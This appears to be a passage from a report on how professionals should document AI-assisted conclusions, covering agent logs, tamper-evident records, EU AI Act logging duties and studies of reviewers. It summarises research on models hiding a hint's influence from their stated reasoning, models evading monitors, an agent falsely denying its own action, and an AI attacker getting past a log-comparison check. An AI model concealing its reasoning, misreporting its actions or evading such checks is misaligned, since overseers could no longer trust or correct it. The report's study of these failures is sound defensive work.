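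Logs can also lose content without any tampering. Another harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model to send a single call, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, content was missing from the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. If the lamp agent had requested the cost sheet, the survey and the invoices in one reply, such a log might show only the request for the cost sheet, and the supplier's lawyers could not tell from it that the agent had also requested the invoices.

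Careful reading is not enough to detect these problems. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85%, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Yet when asked to name the fault the agent had been working on, the three AI readers succeeded in 74% to 91% of runs. A log can therefore be very useful for understanding the work even when readers have little sign that part of the log is missing.

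*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder that protects entries against later changes but is explicitly not designed to ensure that the record is complete.

### Writing down what a record supports

Brömme recommends replacing general statements such as "the log is verifiable" with a claim in six parts. For the lamp log, one such claim could be:

- Event: the agent opened the cost sheet.
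- Property: the log entry has not changed since that evening.
- Mechanism: a hash chain, with the final code held by a timestamp service.
- Assumptions: the service is reliable, and the expert still has the full log.
- Limitation: this does not show that the cost sheet is right, or that the agent opened nothing else.
- Threat: someone edits the log later to help one side.

Naming the threat is useful because the same hash chain gives no protection against a harness that leaves something out at the time.

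The most important assumption in Brömme's model is that the people and programs that keep the evidence are separate from those that run the agent. If one team controls the agent, the logger, the signing keys and the audit, the record is weaker evidence. A small firm can get some of this separation from an outside audit service or separately held keys. An AI auditor does not remove the problem, since someone could misconfigure or compromise it too. Brömme admits that collecting evidence about the auditor may only raise the same problem with whoever keeps that evidence.

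Brömme also proposes a measure of capture completeness:

C = M ÷ N

N is the number of events that the log should contain, and M is the number of those events that have a validated record. Suppose the agent must log every document it opens, and the company's document server recorded 30 while the log has 27 of them. C is then 0.9, and three documents are missing from the log. If the expert took N from the agent's own log, she would get 27 ÷ 27 and conclude that nothing was missing. Even a score of 1 would not show whether the agent logged the web pages it opened, because the document server does not record them.

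The model is conceptual, and Brömme did not test an implementation. Its practical value is mostly in the limitation line, which an expert could copy into a report almost unchanged.

### When nobody can confirm the claim

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. To make such a claim auditable, the firm must specify four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The records may then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

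In Zhao's invented case, the agent's log contains a click on "confirm" for an email to a press address. The firm's authorisation server, which records approvals separately, has no approval covering that email. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's log is lost, so the verdict is undecidable, though losing the log is itself a failure.

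Zhao then proves that in some circumstances no amount of checking can support a claim. The proofs use a simple model:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action but never records one that did not happen.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party cannot change these records.
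- A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

A sound rule cannot return "supported" if a violation could have occurred without changing the independent records the rule reads. Signatures, hash chains and timestamps on the audited party's own entries do not change this. The rule also cannot return "supported" if the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, but the independent records do not show that approval for every action.

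The warehouse valuation illustrates the first of these proofs. Suppose the valuer claims that her report includes every yield the agent calculated, and the reviewer has only the report and the agent's log. In one history, the agent calculated 7.0% and 6.5%, and both figures appear in the log and the report. In another, it also calculated 6.8%, which appears in neither. The reviewer sees the same documents in both histories, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable". Signing the log makes no difference, because the signature covers the same entries in both histories.

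The claim is easier to contradict than to support. An opposing expert needs to find only one hidden run, such as the 6.8% calculation, in the AI provider's records. To support the claim, the valuer needs records that would have revealed any hidden run.

It is generous to assume that the audited party never invents an action, since Dai and colleagues made a harness do something close to that. Dropping this assumption would not help establish the valuer's claim, because both histories would still be possible. The stricter assumption is that a sound rule must never be wrong. Auditors don't promise certainty, and Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter). A reviewer who knows that the logging software performed well in tests could reasonably accept a log that is undecidable under a sound rule. The proofs are more useful against vendors who present a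 signed log as complete.

### Does the model's stated reasoning explain its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The lamp log might contain the sentence "The cost sheet describes this company, so I will use it instead of the survey." This reasoning may not be what led the model to choose $35, even though it looks like the explanation the reviewer wanted. An agent's account of its own work can also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied its own action.

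Since 2023, researchers have tested models' explanations of their answers by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they look for any mention of it in the reasoning. In one 2025 study, reasoning models that used the hint revealed this in only 1% to 20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026).

More recent results depend on how hard the hint is to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models on difficult science questions that each model could normally answer. Simple hints put a wrong answer in the text around the question. All eleven models chose that answer more often with the hint than without it, and they often did not mention the hint. The rate at which models followed the hint without disclosing it was 3 percentage points above the no-hint rate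 for gpt-oss-120b and 38 points above it for GPT-5.5.

Complex hints required a calculation to find the wrong answer. Most models followed these hints without disclosing them at a rate close to the no-hint rate. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed them, but it nearly always disclosed them. One explanation is that a model has to write out a hard calculation to complete it, which leaves evidence in the text. If so, a log is more likely to show how the lamp agent did a complicated calculation than why it preferred $35 to $29, because choosing the larger of two numbers takes very little reasoning.

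Whether a model discloses a hint's influence also depends on where the hint came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails. Among answers that matched the preference, every model stated a decision to tailor the answer less often when the information came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also disclosed less when they had to infer the preference from raw documents, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure.

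This is a serious problem for expert evidence because an expert can write a neutral prompt and then give the agent a folder of client emails that make the desired answer obvious. The prompt would look fine when disclosed, and the agent's stated reasoning might not mention the emails' influence.

There is also evidence in favour of explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) found that every tested model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, and that the best explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), however, argues that existing tests suit these explanations poorly, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations each time.

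Newer models may not be easier to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they may be weak evidence about ordinary valuation work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about recent models. It also notes that developers have reason to withhold the raw reasoning because competitors could train on it, so an expert may be unable to obtain it.

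A stated reason is still worth keeping, because the reviewer can check whether it holds up, whatever made the model choose the cost sheet.

### The case for a second record

Dai and colleagues addressed unreliable logs by having separate software keep a second log. A harness has to call the model and act on files and programs even if it leaves this activity out of its own log, so they recorded activity at both points, outside the harness's control, and compared the results with the harness's log. They treated anything missing from the harness's log as a possible omission and anything found only there as a possible fabrication.

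The comparison was tested on 84 runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance. It found 64 of 66 planted alterations. It also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but SWE-agent had dropped tool calls in all 15.

Recording at both points proved necessary. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the log received the result. The record of messages to the model contained the same false result, but the record of programs run showed the original failure, exposing the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

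None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a broader design with separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to memory and delegated tasks. Each recorder numbers its own entries, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This method covers only the channels that have a recorder.

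A valuer working alone is unlikely to build any of this, but her AI provider may already have a second record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched their own record exactly. She would need to confirm beforehand that the provider keeps such copies, which it would not under a zero-retention contract, and that it will let her retrieve them. The provider's copies don't cover calculations that a program ran on her own computer.

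Storage is a minor problem. The second record needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, and 2.78 times as much the way Dai and colleagues stored it. Setting up the comparison takes more work, because every log format needs its own rules and a list of harmless differences. With only the exceptions chosen in advance, the check raised 37 false alarms on one set of 115 unaltered logs. Adding more exceptions reduced that to one, but Dai and colleagues wrote some of them after reading the logs. An AI attacker that knew the rules also got past the check by repeating genuine sentences from the log where they did not belong. A one-line fix to a stricter version of the check then stopped all 50 of the attacker's next attempts.

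The risk to confidentiality may be the largest drawback of a second record for professionals, since it can put another copy of the client's documents under someone else's control. Brömme points out that recording more also creates problems with privacy and deletion. Storing only hashes outside the firm reduces this risk, but the firm cannot recover a missing document from its hash.

It is also unclear whether such a record stays complete and fast under real load, a question raised in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026). Dai and colleagues ran software tasks of at most seven minutes, far shorter than a valuation that takes an agent several days. They also assumed that whoever operates the second recorder is honest, except where they could compare its record with the provider's copies.

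For a routine valuation, a saved chat and a timestamp are probably enough. A second record is easier to justify in a large, contested case, where the expert may have to show that she did not run the analysis many times.

### Logging law and draft standards

The main law on AI logs is the EU's AI Act. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and who verified the results, only for certain biometric systems. It does not mention hash chains or a second record.

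These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

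*High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight areas Annex III covers, including employment, law enforcement, essential services and the administration of justice. The justice category covers AI intended to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. *Recital 61* extends this to bodies such as arbitration tribunals when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, and excludes purely administrative tasks. The classification applies to the professionals in this report roughly as follows.

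| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A tool that analyses a case's facts to choose precedents for a judge | Yes |
| A tool that searches precedents by keyword for a judge | No |
| A tool that drafts a judge's decision from the facts | Yes |
| A tool that helps an arbitrator interpret the evidence in a binding case | Yes |
| A consultant's tool for ranking job applicants | Generally yes |
| A lawyer's tool for researching or drafting a client's arguments | Apparently not |
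| A tool used by an expert whom one side hired | Apparently not |
| A tool for valuing a warehouse or testing a company's accounts | Not in itself |

The examples about judges follow European Commission guidance and the Commission's page on the *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. The entries for lawyers and party-appointed experts are inferences from the wording, since these people work for a client, not the judge. A court-appointed expert is a harder case, because she might be acting on the judge's behalf. Most of the signed conclusions discussed here therefore seem to fall outside the Act's logging duties.

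Even where the duties apply, the minimum retention period is short. Article 19 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the organisation using the system, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws may require a longer one. American valuers keep workfiles for at least five years and auditors for seven, so a log kept only for the AI Act's minimum could be deleted long before anyone disputes the conclusion.

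Technical standards may eventually fill in what a log should contain. Zhao reviewed the guidance current in September 2026:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had two drafts. AI 300-1, from July, covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. AI 200-2, from August, concerns how to evaluate AI systems.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, had a September draft on identifying and authorising AI agents. It requires tamper-evident audit records and says that a confirmation click is not authorisation in itself.
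- OWASP, a software security organisation, published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents in December 2025. It asks for logs that include the details of each action.
- The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

The IETF draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log that met this minimum might record that the warehouse agent calculated an average, but not which sales it left out. Zhao wants future guidance to require a named second writer for every type of consequential action and routine comparison of the two records.

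## What should the file contain, and does fuller documentation lead to better checking?

Few jobs justify a second recorder, but every report needs a file that a valuer working alone can put together, preferably in under an hour. The valuation and audit standards each cover part of this file, but none clearly requires all of it.

### A minimum file

When an AI tool has helped to form a conclusion, the signer should keep seven things:

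1. The question as put to the AI. This means the exact wording of every prompt that led to something in the report, with a list of the files supplied. Either can slant the answer.
2. The sources as they stood. She needs a copy of each page the conclusion depends on, with the passage marked, because web pages and databases change.
3. The tool and version, with the date and any settings. Without them, nobody can tell whether a validation study covers the tool she used.
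4. The outputs relied on, saved whole. The tool may never give the same answer again, and a reader can compare the saved answer with the report to see what she changed.
5. Contrary results. This means any different answer on a point that decides the conclusion, with a line on why she rejected it.
6. The checks made, by whom and when. "Citations verified" is nearly useless. "Opened the survey at page 14, and 7.5% is the figure for offices" tells the reader what someone did and found.
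7. The signer's own reasons. A few sentences are enough, preferably written and dated before she sees the AI's answer.

Contrary results are the easiest item to leave out, and a reader will struggle to notice that they are missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. The best one caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. (Litvak did not measure false alarms.)

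The entry on checks should record what the cited page says, not only that someone checked it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes two proposals for American lawyers. The State Bar of California wants them to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate, and Texas may require anyone who signs a filing to state that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A careless lawyer can sign that statement without opening a case, as Mike Sethi signed his asylum brief, but would find it harder to write down what a cited page says without looking at it.

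### Would it have exposed the known failures?

| Failure | Item that would have exposed it | What a reader would have found |
|---|---|---|
| The expert in *Weber* forgot his Copilot prompt | Question | The prompt |
| 3M's expert asked ChatGPT to show 0% fault | Question | The request |
| The *Kohls* declaration cited articles that do not exist | Sources, checks | No copies of the articles |
| The *Farris* brief misquoted real cases | Sources | No passage to mark |
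| NuVasive's expert relied on a score he did not understand | Signer's reasons | No reason except the score |
| The warehouse valuer used the yield for offices | Sources | A page giving 6.5% for warehouses |
| An agent fitted 100 models and reported one | Contrary results | The other 99 |
| The warehouse agent tried a 6.8% yield and did not mention it | None, unless the software reveals it | |
| The lamp company's cost sheet left out packaging | None, unless someone checked the invoices | |
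| An adviser ran 40 analyses and passed on one | None | |
| The agent's software dropped messages from its log | None | |
| An expert used a chatbot on her phone and hid it | None | |

The failures in the first seven rows shaped the list, so they make it look better than it is. Recording the tool and version would not have exposed any failure in the table, but it is still worth doing because it takes one line.

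In most of the last five rows, the missing information never reached the signer, or she kept it out of the file, so a longer checklist would not help. Someone else has to hold a record, such as the AI provider's copy of the calls. The cost sheet is different because she would have documented her work completely and honestly, but the source would be wrong.

### How much to keep

The records a valuer keeps should depend mainly on what the AI did. If she uses it just to fix her commas, she should not have to keep seven items.

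| What the AI did | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | Nothing |
| Rewrote the signer's paragraphs | Her text before and after |
| Found or filtered sources | The prompts, the tool and version, and a list of what it returned |
| Summarised documents or made calculations | The same, plus the outputs, source pages and checks |
| Chose the method or a key figure, or formed the conclusion | All seven items |

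The stakes should determine who checks the work and how thoroughly. For a routine loan on a small warehouse, the valuer could check the yield and income herself. For a contested $50 million damages claim, a colleague who did not prepare the report should check every figure that matters, someone should rerun the AI's main choices, and a timestamp service should hold the log's final code.

A firm may also want to stop reviewing some low-stakes task, such as AI summaries of leases. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, gives a rule for when to stop. If the firm can accept an error rate of q, it should first audit about 3/q pieces of that work and find no errors. For a rate of 2%, that is 150 summaries. If the true rate were 2%, an audit of 150 summaries would find no errors only about 5% of the time.

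Guessing the error rate is risky. In the paper's experiment, reviewers assumed that 3% of drafts had an error when 30% did. They looked up no sources in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers given the true rate looked up at least one source in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. These results may not apply to professionals, but a firm that tells its staff a tool is "97% accurate" should know where that number came from.

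It is hard to decide which row a use of AI belongs in. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, requires authors for its 2027 meeting to disclose substantive AI use but not minor copy-editing or improvements to grammar and clarity. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, has a similar rule, and *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) counts generating ideas as a substantive use. By that standard, a valuer who asks a chatbot how people usually value warehouses has probably made substantive use of AI, even if she would have chosen the same method anyway.

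Editing can also change the substance. If a chatbot turns "the leak may have caused the damage" into "the leak caused the damage", the sentence is clearer, but the opinion is different. A useful test is whether a different output could have changed the conclusion or the evidence the signer saw. The signer can't always tell in advance, so it is safer to save the chat and decide later whether it belongs in the file. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* avoids some of this difficulty by suggesting an "AI methodology" paragraph in every paper, even those written without AI.

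### Do reviewers catch more errors when they have more to read?

Everything from the valuer's workfile to the graphs that Kim and colleagues built with LEDGER is based on the assumption that people check better when they have fuller documentation. The experiments only partly support this assumption.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants' own answers were right.

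| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| All three | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both situations, but when the AI was wrong, about two-thirds of people still accepted its answer, and people clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. The researchers made the test hard by choosing questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot. The participants were laypeople who earned $3.75 and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

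Explanations appeared more helpful in an experiment with professionals. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

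Some of this gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When the researchers looked only at cases where the advice was equally good in every format, explanations had no significant effect, although this restriction also removed cases where explanations might have helped most. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI about 30% of the time in both groups. The study is good evidence that AI advice can help experts, but weaker evidence that explanations help them catch the AI's errors.

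Expertise does not always protect people this well. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI tool. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

Agent logs have a similar problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. One display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The other added the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence, which is roughly what a good claim-to-evidence record would offer.

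People who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the linked display and 271 without it. Overall accuracy was 77% with the linked display and 73% without it, but that difference means little with only 12 people. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the linked display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. One possible reason is that the display put a green tick beside any requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. One participant also said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

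A passing test can mislead people in much the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with an AI coding agent on six tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still fixed only 28 of 71 defects. Of the 43 they missed, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) also found developers treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. If the file records that all checks passed, it should therefore also list what those checks could have caught.

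The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped, since fixing a defect also takes time. A visible failure may have made them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

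Hiding the AI's answer at first may improve checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's leading answers helped people when the AI was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. This gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer. The bank's reviewer could check the warehouse report this way without changing which documents are in the file. Someone hands her the market survey and asks what yield it gives for warehouses. She writes down 6.5% before opening the report, which gives 7.5%.

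None of these experiments involved valuers or auditors, and there is also little research on lawyers. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an approach that flags omissions and unsupported claims for the person checking a summary. Because omissions are so hard to find, this seems a better use of a reviewer's time than reading a longer log.

### Can review keep up with AI output?

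A reviewer with a good file still needs time to read it. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), when V pieces of work arrive in a period and each needs L hours of review, proper review is possible only if V × L is no more than the hours available. The paper gives the number of errors that get through as V × p × (1 − d), where p is the share of work with an error and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

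Suppose a valuation firm's reviewer has 40 hours a week and receives 20 reports, 10% of which contain an error. With two hours for each report, she catches 80% of the errors and misses 0.4 a week. The firm then adopts AI and sends her 60 reports a week. She now has 40 minutes for each and catches only 40% of the errors, so she misses 3.6 a week, nine times as many. She also catches 2.4 a week instead of 1.6, so she may think she is doing a better job.

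The drop from 80% to 40% is invented, and neither Grunde-McLaughlin's team nor Dissanayake's varied how much time people had, though some of Dissanayake's interviewees said they checked less when rushed. There is better evidence from patent offices. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, when a promotion leaves patent examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

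Software companies have already gone through this increase in volume. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to handle.

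| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and to have approved the extra changes quickly or not at all.

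This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did follow-up fixes. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so its experience may not be typical.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For the most automated contributors ("fleet operators"), the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. The gap between ordinary AI-assisted changes and the rest disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so low review rates may be concentrated among a few heavy users.

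Firms could give more of the reviewing to AI, as this company did, but the choice of tool matters a great deal. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. More material does not necessarily help AI reviewers either. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), models that received a paper's figures as well as its text gave slightly higher scores and found fewer errors.

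### Can a file show that the signer understood the work?

A signer can also have a chatbot write "the signer's own reasons". STOC's organisers face the same problem with research papers, and worry that AI now lets people write about important open problems without understanding them or being able to answer basic questions about the results. Their public list shows 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years.

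Every submission for 2027 therefore needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI for the slides and editing, but a human author must give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and 1,665 of them at 25 minutes each would take nearly 700 hours. But reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

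It is too early to know whether the rule works, because authors will not hear the decisions until February 2027. A video is harder to fake than a paragraph, but someone can rehearse a script that AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. The rule could also penalise people who understand their work but explain it badly.

Live questions are a better test. Expert witnesses face them in cross-examination, but valuers and auditors usually don't. Before a valuer signs, a colleague could pick two figures from her report and ask where they came from and why they suit the building. This would take ten minutes, and the warehouse valuer would probably have had to open the survey to answer. The conversation matters more than the record of it, but the file should include the questions and answers.

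### Formality, cost and the human standard

A fair objection is that a seven-item file will become a formality. People already fill in checklists without doing the work, and the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin's experiment suggest that a tidy file could make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Requiring page numbers and findings helps a little. Spot checks by someone who opens the sources would help more, because a signer who expects a check has a reason to fill in the file honestly.

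But a file can be useful even if most routine reviewers skim it. An opposing lawyer has days to check it and a strong motive, unlike the people in the experiments, who had minutes and little reason to care. The log of 3M's expert shows what such a reader can do with a record. The best argument for the minimum file is therefore that it lets someone check properly in a dispute. The evidence that it will help reviewers catch errors before then is much weaker.

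Cost is a fair concern for small firms. If the valuer charges $3,000 for a report and her time is worth $150 an hour, a file that takes 40 minutes costs $100, or about 3% of the fee. The same file would take a third of the fee for a $300 report, so people who do low-fee, routine work need the lighter versions. Large firms can also pay for databases and AI checkers more easily. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 needed 15.3 steps on average to check one short legal excerpt, and they warn that people without commercial databases are at a disadvantage. The minimum file should therefore not require paid software. Money does not guarantee good checking, since *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports AI fabrications in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

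The last objection, that nobody ever held human experts to this standard, is partly right. Human review has never been very good. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Nobody asks a valuer to record every thought she had while estimating a yield, either.

Two of the items, the prompt and the tool version, do apply only to AI. They are justified because a valuer can ask a junior colleague next year about the comparable sales he chose, but she can't ask a model that the provider has retired. The other five items are reasonable for any work that someone else will rely on.

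The comparison with humans is also a reason to limit how much documentation is required. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment did better with AI than without it, even though its advice was sometimes wrong. If the paperwork is so heavy that professionals avoid a tool that helps them, or use it without disclosing it, their clients will be worse off.
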